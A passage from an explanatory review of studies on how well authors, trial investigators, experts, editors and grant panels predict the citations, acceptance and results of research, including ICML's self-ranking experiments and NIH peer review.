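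Su and colleagues also sorted each author's papers by review score instead of by the author's ranking, and compared the top and bottom papers. They did this separately for accepted and rejected papers. The table gives average citations, then how many of the 22 most cited papers were at the top or bottom of an author's list.

| Sorted by | Accepted, top | Accepted, bottom | Rejected, top | Rejected, bottom | Most cited, top | Most cited, bottom |
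|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Review score after authors' replies | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 14 | 8 |
| Review score before replies | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 14 | 6 |

The gap in citations between top and bottom papers was statistically significant only for the authors' rankings, and Su and colleagues conclude that rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, that conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a 5, a lower score than the authors' other submissions received, so it raises the top average for rankings and the bottom average for review scores. If it was counted once in each average across the 280 authors with several accepted papers, removing it would leave top and bottom papers averaging about 24 and 14 citations by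 the authors' rankings, and 26 and 14 by final review scores. Authors and reviewers would then predict citations about equally well. The 75th percentiles, which one extreme paper barely affects, are also the same for both methods, at 21 citations for top papers and 15 for bottom ones.

Among rejected papers, the authors' advantage is more robust because it doesn't depend on any single paper. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not distinguish carefully between papers they consider too weak to accept. The comparison also puts reviewers at a disadvantage. ICML had already used their scores to decide which papers to accept, so comparing papers only within the accepted or rejected group discards much of the information in those scores.

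Authors' rankings appear to add information to review scores. Su and colleagues compared papers by the same author that had received similar scores. The paper its author ranked higher still tended to gain more citations, and the gap was wider among papers with high scores. Rankings may therefore be most useful for choosing among strong papers, such as when a conference gives awards.

### Foresight or promotion

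Authors can affect how many citations their papers get. They might cite their favourites more often in later work, post them online sooner or talk about them more. Any of these could lead to the papers they rank higher getting more citations, even if they couldn't predict which papers would do well.

Su and colleagues checked the explanations they could measure. On average, top-ranked papers appeared as preprints on 4 March 2023 and lowest-ranked ones on 8 March, a difference too small to matter. The pattern held when self-citations were removed. Authors also did not write significantly longer replies to the reviewers of their preferred papers, so they don't seem to have defended those papers harder.

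Publicity is harder to rule out. In the first two months after the conference opened, top-ranked papers gained 1.62 citations on average, more than twice as many as lowest-ranked ones. Su and colleagues argue that publicity at the conference could not have caused this, because new papers take months to write. But authors can promote a paper well before a conference. More than half of the papers were online before the authors received their reviews, and talks about one of them in the spring could have influenced papers that came out in August. Excluding self-citations doesn't solve this problem, because promotion is meant to get other people to cite the work.

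Some authors may also have had outside evidence when they ranked their papers. More than a quarter of the papers were online before the submission deadline, so their authors could already have seen how readers responded. Su and colleagues suggest that lowest-ranked papers were more likely to have been rejected by an earlier conference, in which case the ranking would partly reflect the previous reviewers' opinions.

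A committee can use an author's ranking to pick out papers likely to be cited, whatever causes the citation gap, but the cause matters a lot to a researcher deciding what to work on. If promotion explains the gap, the author could have promoted a different paper and given it the extra citations. Randomly choosing which of an author's papers to publicise would separate the two explanations, but the ICML 2023 experiment did not do this. The participating authors were also judging finished papers whose results they knew, which is easier than choosing between projects that nobody has started.

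### Judging papers after the citations have come in

Other researchers have asked scientists to assess their own papers years after publication. These judgements show how closely authors' opinions match citation counts, but they are not predictions, because the authors had years to learn how the papers were received.

Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen ran the largest of these surveys for *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016). They contacted 19,546 researchers at three American universities, and about 1,800 took part. Each participant saw up to ten pairs of papers and chose the paper in each pair that had influenced their own research more. The survey showed titles, authors, journals and years, but no citation counts.

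When both papers were their own, respondents chose the more cited one 61% of the time, and nearly 75% of the time when the papers were at least 50 citations apart. The 61% may understate the agreement, because respondents also tended to prefer their newer papers, which had less time to collect citations. Between two highly cited papers by other people, respondents chose the more cited one only 51% of the time, even though the citation counts could differ by thousands.

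Radicchi and colleagues offer two explanations for the better agreement on respondents' own papers. Authors may be the best judges of work they know thoroughly, or they may know their citation counts and let these shape their opinions. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. At ICML, authors ranked their papers before almost all of the citations existed, so that experiment is much stronger evidence of foresight, despite its short follow-up.

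The survey also measured how much researchers favour their own work. Radicchi and colleagues paired one of the respondent's papers with one of the ten most cited papers by other people in the respondent's reference lists. The respondent's paper had more citations in only 0.5% of these pairs, but respondents chose it as the greater influence on their own research 61% of the time. Most researchers build on their earlier work, so this preference is not necessarily vanity. Whatever its cause, it is a reason to ask authors only for comparisons among their own papers, where it cannot favour one paper just for being theirs.

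In a survey published in Nature in 2014, John Ioannidis and colleagues put similar questions to 400 of the most cited authors in biomedicine. Each was asked to score their ten most cited papers from 2005 to 2008 on six qualities, such as how surprising the work was and how broad an interest it had. Nassi-Calò (2014) reports in *Paper investigates* that 123 authors replied, and only 20 of them (16%) said that their most important paper from those years was outside the ten. This is a loose form of agreement, since an author's most important paper could be their tenth most cited and still count. The questionnaire also drew attention to the ten papers, and the respondents had all benefited from citations in their careers, so the sample excluded scientists whose best ideas went unnoticed.

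In *Citation rates and perceptions of scientific contribution*, Aksnes (2006) asked scientists about their publications and citation counts. The counts matched the scientists' own assessments reasonably well overall, and were best at identifying major and minor contributions. But Aksnes concluded that they were not a reliable guide to a single article's contribution. Review articles, which summarise other people's research, had far more citations than their authors thought they deserved.

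This slightly weakens the ICML result as evidence about influence. The survey asked authors to rank their papers by quality, and even authors who could foresee citations perfectly would not always rank their most cited paper first. Some of the "errors" in their rankings may therefore be cases where they valued something that citations do not capture.

### Use in conference decisions

After further trials in 2024 and 2025 that did not affect decisions, ICML 2026, which received 26,600 submissions, became the first conference to use authors' rankings in its formal process. Its integrity chairs, Weijie Su and Buxin Su, had both worked on the 2023 experiment, and they describe the rules in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*.

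Authors with several submissions could rank them after the deadline. ICML then used the rankings to adjust the scores from the first reviews, averaging the results when several co-authors had ranked the same paper. It told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, whether a paper's adjusted score was far from its review score, and they could then re-read the reviews or find another reviewer. ICML did not use the adjusted scores to accept or reject papers.

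In the earlier example, where the scores 5, 7 and 4 became 6, 6 and 4, papers A and B would each have a gap of one point and C would have none. ICML did not tell area chairs the direction of the gap, so they would not know that the author thought A underrated and B overrated. This makes it much less attractive to rank an outstanding paper last in order to help borderline ones, because all of them would get extra scrutiny and the borderline papers would not get higher scores.

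Su's theorem does not fully cover the policy, however. Su and Su chose simple averaging across co-authors because it had reduced errors the most in their trials, but *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* acknowledges that this method does not generally guarantee that ranking honestly is an author's best strategy. Several researchers who commented on that experiment raised more ordinary motives for dishonesty. Authors might favour papers on which they are first author, or those of students about to graduate. The head of a large laboratory could use a ranking to decide which junior colleague gets a second chance. Because conferences recur every year, authors could also learn by trial and error how to exploit the rules.

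Commenters also worried about fairness, because long rankings make scores more accurate than short ones do, and senior researchers submit more papers. In reply, Su and colleagues tested splitting each author's list into smaller groups by topic. This raised the error for the two authors with 17 papers from 1.00 to 1.35 and lowered it for authors with two papers from 2.17 to 2.10. Across all authors, the adjusted scores still had about 21% less error than the raw ones.

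*Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes using authors' rankings to help choose award winners as well. The theory suits awards better than acceptance decisions because only papers with the very highest scores win awards, so an author gains little from lowering a strong paper's score to raise a weaker one's.

Nobody yet knows how well rankings work when they have consequences. In May 2026, Su and colleagues wrote that a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at ICML 2026, and they expected to report findings later that year. No results from that experiment or from the trials of 2024 and 2025 seem to have appeared by early December.

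## Investigators' predictions of how their studies will turn out

Scientists predicting how a study will turn out have no data yet, whereas authors who predict acceptance or rank their papers are judging finished work. The study's outcome also depends on the world as well as on other people. Clinical trials are well suited to testing such predictions because their organisers publicly register the main outcome they will measure, the target number of patients and the planned completion date, so anyone can later check what happened.

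### Principal investigators and their own trials

Each month from September 2013 to April 2017, Benjamin and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, for new trials that had not started recruiting. Within about six and a half months of a trial's registration, they emailed a short survey to its principal investigator, the scientist in charge. They asked each investigator about only one trial and offered no payment. Of the 4,443 investigators, 740 replied (16.7%).

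The investigators estimated the probability that their trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome (the main measure of whether the treatment works), that it would recruit its full target of patients, and that it would close by the completion date in its original registration. Benjamin and colleagues could check the prediction about the completion date more often than the other two, because a trial still running after that date has already missed it.

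| | Positive primary outcome | Full recruitment | Completion on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts checked | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Mean forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Median forecast | 66% | 90% | 80% |
| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Forecasts of 90% or more | 22.1% | 56.2% | 33.6% |
| Forecasts of 10% or less | 15.4% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
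| Brier score for the historical base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Benjamin and colleagues compared the investigators with two forecasters who know nothing about the individual trial. One always says 50% and so scores 0.25. The other always states a historical base rate: 48.3% for a positive result, based on published success rates in drug development, 54.0% for full recruitment and 27.3% for completion on time. The investigators did no better than either on results, and much worse than both on recruitment and completion. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because the last two base rates come from trials registered in the same years, and nobody could have looked them up at the time.)

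### How a score of 0.25 can hide real skill

The forecasts of results had an AUC of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.85), which is clearly better than guessing, but their Brier score was the same as if every forecast had been 50%.

The split of the Brier score into a miscalibration penalty, a discrimination credit and a base-rate term explains how both can be true. Benjamin and colleagues put the penalty for the forecasts about results at 0.064. With 43.3% of trials positive, the base-rate term is $0.433 \times 0.567 = 0.246$. For the total to be 0.25, the credit must be about 0.06:

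$$0.064 - 0.06 + 0.246 = 0.25.$$

The investigators lost almost exactly as much through poor calibration as they gained by distinguishing between trials. If they had ranked the trials the same way but given accurate probabilities, they would have scored about 0.19. The same calculation gives a gain of only about 0.015 and a loss of 0.150 for recruitment, and a gain of only about 0.002 and a loss of 0.406 for completion.

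Optimism accounts for less than half of the penalty on results. The forecasts were 16.3 points too high on average, and subtracting that amount from each would improve the score by $0.163^2 = 0.027$, to about 0.22. Most of the rest probably comes from overly extreme forecasts, since 37.5% of investigators gave a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. Benjamin and colleagues note that researchers often design trials with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's effect if it is as large as they assume. Even an investigator who is sure of that effect should forecast 80% in such a trial, but more than a fifth of investigators said 90% or higher.

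Each investigator forecast a single trial, so the AUC describes investigators as a group. It does not measure whether an investigator with two ideas for a trial could pick the better one. Some of the group's skill may come from facts that any outsider could look up, such as the type of treatment or the phase of testing.

Only 104 of the 740 trials had results that Benjamin and colleagues could use, and those trials were larger and more often randomised than the trials of investigators who didn't reply. Among the trials for which they knew all three outcomes, the forecasts of recruitment and completion were somewhat more accurate, perhaps because well-run trials report sooner. They suspect the full sample also makes investigators look better than they are. As with the NeurIPS authors, some answers may not have been candid. Some investigators may have wanted to project confidence, and others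 may have said 50%, the most common answer about results, because they thought a scientist running a trial ought to be uncertain.

### The planning fallacy

Investigators gave their trials a 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% of the trials did. Psychologists call this kind of error the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when one knows that similar projects usually run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s.

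The usual explanation is that people forecast by imagining the steps of their plan, which Kahneman and Tversky called the inside view. Each step looks manageable, and it is hard to picture all the ways one could go wrong. But suppose a trial has ten steps, such as obtaining ethics approval and opening each hospital site, and each has an independent 90% chance of being on schedule. If any delay makes the whole trial late, its chance of finishing on time is only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. Forecasters who take the outside view ignore the plan and look at how often comparable projects finished on time. Among the trials behind the historical base rate, 27.3% did, and even that is probably too high, because it leaves out trials that were still running.

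Taking the outside view, by forecasting from a statistic about other people's trials, would have improved the Brier score for completion from 0.52 to 0.14. Lowering each of the investigators' own forecasts by the average error of 58.8 points would have helped less, giving a score of about 0.17, because the investigators could barely predict which trials would be late despite knowing their own sites and staff.

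The strict scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat. A trial that closed a day late or recruited 99% of its target counted as a failure, even though the investigator might have meant "roughly on time". Some investigators may also have registered an ambitious date to satisfy a funder. That would explain why so many trials missed their dates, but an investigator who knew the date was unrealistic should have given it low odds.

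### Experts predicting experiments they did not run

Investigators have a stake in their own trials, which could explain why they expect too many positive results. If so, people not involved in a study should have more realistic expectations of its results.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 314 academic economists and psychologists to forecast the results of an experiment. Almost 10,000 people on an online job site alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. There were 18 versions of the instructions, each seen by about 550 people, which tried to motivate them in different ways, such as pay per point, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores. The forecasters learned the average scores for three versions with simple rates of pay and predicted the other 15. To reward accuracy, DellaVigna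 and Pope paid five randomly chosen forecasters up to $1,000 each, with deductions for errors. Of the academics contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

The average of the experts' forecasts was accurate. It correlated at 0.77 with the actual scores and missed by 94 points on average, about 5% of a typical score. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and the averaged forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. Averaging just five experts' forecasts achieved most of that gain, reducing the error to 114 points.

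DellaVigna and Pope found that full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and that highly cited researchers did no better than others. Having written a paper on the kind of motivation in question made no difference, nor did having run studies on the same site. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better and doctoral students to do worse. Past accuracy was a better guide than credentials. The fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students with the best predicted accuracy, based partly on how well they forecast another version of the experiment, outperformed the experts by 15%.

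The academic experts were more accurate than non-experts by one measure but not by another. Undergraduates, business students and workers from the online site all made larger errors in points than the experts. But they ranked the 15 versions just as well, with an average rank correlation of about 0.4 per person, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect order. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the correlation was 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the experts.

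Many of the online workers guessed too low for every version, which made their forecasts less accurate but didn't change how they ranked the versions. DellaVigna and Pope described this with a statistical model of two kinds of forecaster. One kind guesses about 25 points too low on average, while the other guesses about 193 points too low and has more than twice as much random error. They estimated that 89% of the experts were the more accurate kind, compared with 32% of the online workers. Academic training seems mainly to have given the experts a sense of the right range.

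The key-pressing task was artificial, and most people spent only minutes on their forecasts. They could also see from the three known scores roughly where the answers lay. An investigator planning a new trial may have no comparable results to work from.

### Results from many studies

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) looked at a much wider range of studies. They analysed the 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results.

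Forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. In a summary of the findings, the Social Science Prediction Platform recommends averaging even a small group of forecasts, giving more weight to people with a good record, and moving the result part of the way towards a realistic benchmark.

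Most people who forecast on such a site have no stake in the study, so personal involvement cannot be the only source of optimism about results. Successful treatments are over-represented in the published literature, which probably contributes to optimism among both insiders and outsiders.

Forecasters do not always rank outcomes correctly either. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, gathered 104 papers containing forecasts of research results, including forecasts of replications. In one example, researchers handed in "lost" wallets and recorded how many reached their owners. Economists predicted return rates of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for those with $13 and 66% for those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists missed the main finding, that people return a wallet more often when it holds more money. Across the papers,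 Evans and colleagues tested six ways of using a group's forecasts to pick the more effective of two policies, and only some beat random guessing.

### Analysts with data in hand

The clearest comparison of insiders with outsiders comes from brain imaging. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of people making decisions about gambles. Each team reported whether the scans supported nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. The teams often disagreed because they processed the data differently.

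The organisers also ran two prediction markets for ten days, one for members of the analysis teams and one for researchers outside them. Participants traded contracts whose value depended on the fraction of teams reporting a significant result, so the final price can be read as the group's forecast of that fraction. Team members had worked with the data and knew their own team's answers, while the outsiders had neither advantage.

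The table groups the hypotheses by how much the teams agreed. Its averages and rank correlations are calculated from the final prices that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published.

| | Teams with a significant result | Team members' forecast | Outsiders' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 5 (most teams said yes) | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Hypotheses 1–4 and 6 (teams divided) | 29% | 78% | 78% |
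| Hypotheses 7–9 (nearly all said no) | 6% | 18% | 54% |
| All nine | 28% | 60% | 69% |
| Rank correlation with the actual fractions | – | 0.96 | 0.55 |

Team members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, but their forecasts were 32 points too high on average. Outsiders' forecasts were 41 points too high on average, and their ranking was much worse. Their rank correlation of 0.55 could easily arise by chance with only nine hypotheses, so it is unclear whether they had any ability to rank them.

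The team members' advantage in level came entirely from the four hypotheses on which most teams agreed, where one team's result was a good guide to the results of the other 69. On the five hypotheses that divided the teams, both groups' forecasts averaged 78%, while the actual figure was 29%.

A simple poll of what the traders' own teams had found would have been far more accurate than the market. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that the active traders did not come from teams with unusually many positive results. On every hypothesis, the share of active traders whose own team had found an effect was within nine percentage points of the share among all teams. Most traders bet in line with their own team's result, but those who bet against it tended to take larger positions, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues attribute the inflated prices to those positions. Self-rated expertise in brain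 imaging had almost no correlation with profits.

### What involvement adds and what it distorts

Team members in the imaging study had seen the data but had no particular reason to want a hypothesis to be true, whereas principal investigators starting a trial have a personal stake but no results. Access to data clearly improved the ordering in the imaging study. Benjamin and colleagues did not ask outsiders to forecast the same trials, so it is harder to tell whether the investigators' involvement gave them any insight.

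The evidence that a personal stake inflates forecasts of results is fairly weak. Benjamin and colleagues describe an earlier study of neurology trials in which researchers working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts were. Outsiders on the Social Science Prediction Platform and in the imaging market also made high forecasts. Together, these findings suggest that much of the optimism is common across the research community, so a colleague in the same field who gives a second opinion may share the investigator's bias.

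Specialists can also be slow to revise optimistic forecasts. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters overestimated the effect of a programme that turned out to have none, and learning of equally disappointing pilot results did little to change their forecasts. Self-described experts in the subject were especially resistant. They were not members of the research team, so a stake in that trial cannot explain their resistance.

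Involvement probably distorts investigators' judgement most when they predict whether they will meet deadlines, since the planning fallacy concerns people's own projects. The trial data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because outsiders who saw the same plans might have been just as optimistic. Either way, funders comparing proposed trials have reason to lower investigators' forecasts of positive results but still give them some weight. They should estimate the odds of finishing on time from the records of earlier trials.

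## How editors, reviewers and grant panels predict citations

Editors, reviewers and grant panels know a submission in less detail than its authors do, but they usually have no stake in it and see more of the work it competes with. Journals and funders rely on their judgement to decide what to publish and fund. Researchers have mostly tested this judgement by checking whether highly rated papers and proposals later gain more citations.

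### Experts scoring published papers

In *The Assessment of Science*, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) studied two sets of papers from 2005. One had 716 papers from research supported by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Two experts had independently scored each paper. The other set had 5,811 papers from Faculty of 1000, a service in which experts recommend important work in biology and medicine. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki counted citations about six years after publication and calculated several correlations.

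| Correlation between | Wellcome Trust papers | Faculty of 1000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's score and citations | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| The same, controlling for impact factor | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two experts' scores | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| An expert's score and impact factor | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The experts knew where each paper had appeared, and their scores correlated more strongly with the journal's impact factor (the average number of citations its recent papers receive) than with another expert's score. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki also compared Faculty of 1000 papers that each had between 90 and 110 citations. Experts were about ten times as likely to call a paper "exceptional" if its journal had an impact factor above 20 rather than below 10.

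It is unclear how much of the experts' success is due to the journal. If experts and journal editors recognise the same good papers, controlling for impact factor removes some of the experts' real skill, and 0.15 is too low for the Wellcome papers. If experts rely on the journal's name, 0.38 is too high, because it partly reflects the editors' skill and the journal's own effect on citations. When the same paper appears in two journals, the version in the higher-impact journal gets more citations. The experts' own skill probably lies somewhere between the two figures.

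Low agreement between experts also limits how well any one of them can predict. Suppose each score is the paper's merit plus an independent error. The average of $n$ experts' scores would then correlate with citations at

$$0.38 \times \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + 0.36(n-1)}}.$$

The formula gives 0.54 for five experts and approaches 0.63 for a very large group. Averaging would help a lot, but less than the formula implies, because a famous journal shifts all the experts' judgments in the same direction. Adding more experts would not raise the figure above 0.63, because citations depend on much besides the merit that experts can see.

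### Editors and prize committees

Between August 2015 and December 2016, ten editors at The BMJ, a leading medical journal, independently predicted how often research manuscripts would be cited, shortly before discussing them at editorial meetings. For each manuscript, they chose between no citations, fewer than the journal's average, about the average (10 to 17) and more, counting the year of publication and the year after. In *Evaluation of Editors’ Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, Schroter, Weber and colleagues traced what happened to 530 manuscripts, including those that The BMJ rejected and other journals published.

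They measured the editors' accuracy with kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two sets of labels match and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The two experts who scored each Wellcome paper gave it the same score 47% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 40%, so their kappa was $(0.47 - 0.40)/(1 - 0.40) \approx 0.12$.

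For the BMJ editors, kappa between predicted and actual categories ranged from 0.02 to 0.27, and the share of manuscripts placed in the right category ranged from 31% to 54%. Of the manuscripts published by the end of 2019, 57% gained fewer than ten citations. An editor who always predicted "below average" would have been right for nearly all of those (uncited papers had their own category), and so would probably have been more accurate than most or all of the ten editors. That strategy would have a kappa of 0, because it doesn't distinguish between manuscripts. The real editors did distinguish between them a little, since actual citations tended to rise with the predicted category for all ten, though they varied widely within each category.

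The test was somewhat unfair to the editors, because a manuscript's citations depend partly on which journal publishes it. Manuscripts that The BMJ accepted had a median of 12 citations, and those it rejected had 5. That gap reflects both good selection and the journal's large readership. An editor might have predicted quite well how often a manuscript would be cited if it appeared in The BMJ, but been wrong because a smaller journal published it.

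Prize committees have an easier job because they choose after publication and can take their time. In *Can scientific impact be judged prospectively?*, Lee, Vicente and colleagues (2003) examined 1,682 articles from the journal Human Factors, which names a best paper for each year. The 30 winners averaged 1.32 citations a year, compared with 0.59 for the other articles, and 23 of the 30 were in the more cited half of their year. But only one winner was the most cited article of its year. With about 55 articles a year, random selection would pick the most cited one about once in 55 years, so one success in 30 is little evidence of skill.

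Winning articles gained more than twice as many citations as the others, but Lee and colleagues emphasise that the award explained only 1.4% of the variance in citation rates. That figure understates how well the committees chose, because fewer than 2% of articles won and so rare an award cannot explain much of the variation among the rest. The committees could recognise good papers but not the most influential ones. Experts at Faculty of 1000 had the same difficulty. According to Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki, the ecology papers these experts recommended gained more citations than others on average, but included none of the twelve most cited from 2005.

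### A crowd forecasting COVID-19 preprints

In late 2020, Gordon, Bishop and colleagues asked 49 people to predict publication and citation outcomes for 400 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review (*Forecasting the publication and citation outcomes of COVID-19 preprints*, 2022). The researchers chose the preprints that had attracted the most attention in the news and on social media. Most forecasters had a background in social science, and only 13 said they had published in biomedicine. A typical preprint received 11 forecasts.

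By the end of the survey, journals had published 153 of the preprints. For the other 247, the forecasters gave an average probability of 65% that a journal would publish them within a year of posting, and journals published 52% of them. The forecasts correlated weakly with the outcomes (0.23). Treating an average forecast of 50% or more as a "yes" was correct for 59% of these preprints, compared with 52% for always predicting publication.

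The forecasters estimated the overall rate more accurately than the 13-point error suggests. Across all 400 preprints, their average forecast was 68% and the actual rate was 70%. These averages imply an average forecast of about 73% for the preprints that were already in journals, so few forecasters can have looked those up. They seem to have judged a typical preprint's chances correctly, but not to have allowed enough for the months that some had already gone without being accepted by a journal.

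They predicted citations much better. Gordon and colleagues asked them where each preprint would rank among the 400 after a year, from 0 for the least cited to 100 for the most. The average forecast correlated with the actual rank at 0.75, or at 0.69 for the 247 preprints still unpublished. The forecasts were too close to the middle, with few below 25 or above 75, but this hardly affects the predicted order of the preprints.

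A correlation of 0.69 is far higher than the 0.38 for experts scoring the Wellcome papers, and averaging eleven people's forecasts is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Part of the outcome was already known when the forecasters answered, because two to ten months of each preprint's year had passed and they could look up its citations so far. Gordon and colleagues found no clear sign that forecasts were more accurate for older preprints, as we would expect if early citations had helped a great deal. But a reader can learn a lot from even two months of citations to a paper on an urgent subject. The result supports using crowds to assess papers soon after they appear, but it is weaker evidence about predicting citations before anyone has read the work.

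### What grant scores predict

Grant panels have less information than editors because the research hasn't been done yet. The most extensive evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its panels give each application a percentile score, where lower is better. The NIH then funds applications roughly in order of score until the money runs out.

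Two analyses of the same NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 seem to contradict each other. The first, published in 2015, covered more than 130,000 grants and found that panels could predict output. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These differences remained after the analysis controlled for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the panels were not simply rewarding well-known applicants.

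The second analysis, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, appeared a year later. It covered only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because few applications with worse scores now get funded. Among these grants, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. Their AUC for predicting whether a grant would gain more citations than the median was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

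The two results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' own data, each extra percentile point was associated with about 9.6 fewer citations, or nearly 100 fewer over ten points, while the median grant received about 128. That is a large average difference, but citations varied so much among grants with the same score that scores were almost useless for comparing two applications. Even a weak signal helps a funder that makes thousands of awards, but an applicant who just missed the cut-off has good reason to call the decision arbitrary.

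The two teams also handled time differently. Papers gained about twice as many citations in 2004 as in 1980, and competition became tougher over the same period, so recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for this, which may have made the weak relationship they found look stronger than it was. The 2015 analysis avoided the problem by comparing grants from the same panel and year.

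Fang and colleagues conclude that panels can pick out the very best applications, with scores of 2 or better, but cannot rank those between 3 and 20. They recommend that funders consider choosing among good applications by lottery. However, their evidence that panels have no skill between 3 and 20 is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They compared neighbouring scores and found no significant differences, but outcomes vary so much that the effect of a one-point difference is hard to detect, and they could have missed a gradual decline across the range.

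### Why funded grants hide a panel's skill

Both analyses had to leave out the applications that the NIH rejected, because nobody knows what those projects would have produced. This makes any panel look less skilled than it is, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate it with a test for choosing trainee pilots. Across all applicants, the correlation between test scores and completing the training was 0.64. Among the 13% with the best scores, it was only 0.18, because these candidates were so similar that the same test could barely distinguish between them.

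A standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let $r$ be the correlation among all applicants, and let $u$ be the spread (standard deviation) of scores among the successful ones divided by the spread among all of them. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, the correlation among the successful applicants is

$$r_{\text{funded}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and the panel funds the top fifth of applications, $u$ is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.4 between scores and results across all applications would then fall to 0.2 among the funded ones.

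Fang and colleagues found that panels' scores explained 1% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among funded grants. Applying the same formula in reverse gives a correlation of about 0.19 across all applications. This estimate is rough because citations are very unevenly distributed, and a few huge successes can distort a correlation. But it suggests that restriction of range roughly halves the panels' measured skill, and that they would still be weak predictors if the NIH funded everyone.

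Other parts of the process may also hide how well panels predict. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of these panels, examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17.4% of them. About 15% of the awards went to applications that scored worse than some the NIH rejected, because officials saw promise in them. Officials also negotiated changes to budgets and plans, especially for applications with weaker scores. Both practices improve the projects at the bottom of the funded range, so a panel could judge an application correctly and still seem to have underrated the resulting project.

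This evidence doesn't show what a funder should do at the cut-off. Lindner and Nakamura ask whether panels can tell good applications from bad ones across the whole range, which cannot be tested by studying funded grants. Fang and colleagues ask whether panels can rank applications that are all good. When a funder can afford only the top 10 or 20%, who gets the money depends on how well panels can do the latter.

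### Reviewers who know the topic

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation between 2012 and 2018. The private foundation's records allowed a better test because they included individual reviewers' scores, even for rejected proposals. The researchers modelled each proposal's chance of being funded and used this to correct the relationship between scores and later output. They measured how well a reviewer knew a topic by comparing the proposal's text with the reviewer's publications.

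Reviewers' scores were poor predictors overall, but scores from reviewers who worked on the proposal's topic did predict publications, citations and wider attention. Reviewers who had published in Science or Nature influenced funding decisions more than others did, but their scores were no more predictive.

The topic experts also made larger errors on average. They were accurate about proposals they disliked but much too generous to those they liked, so a topic expert's low score deserves more trust than a high one. Franzoni and colleagues found no evidence that a preference for novel research explained this generosity. The experts may overrate the importance of their own field or promote it deliberately.

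The correction for rejected proposals uses the number of proposals each reviewer had to assess that month. It assumes that this workload affected the funding decision but was unrelated to the quality of the research, which nobody can fully check. The foundation also chose reviewers partly for their expertise, so topic experts may have received proposals that were easier to judge. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) describes a randomised trial designed to remove this second problem. The trial was due to finish in March 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. They would be especially useful because DellaVigna and Pope, among others, found that specialists were no better than other academics at forecasting the results of experiments.

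### Choosing among the rejected

Some funders suspect that averaging reviewers' scores works against unusual ideas that only one reviewer likes. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, therefore gives each reviewer a "golden ticket", the power to fund one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of the same method.

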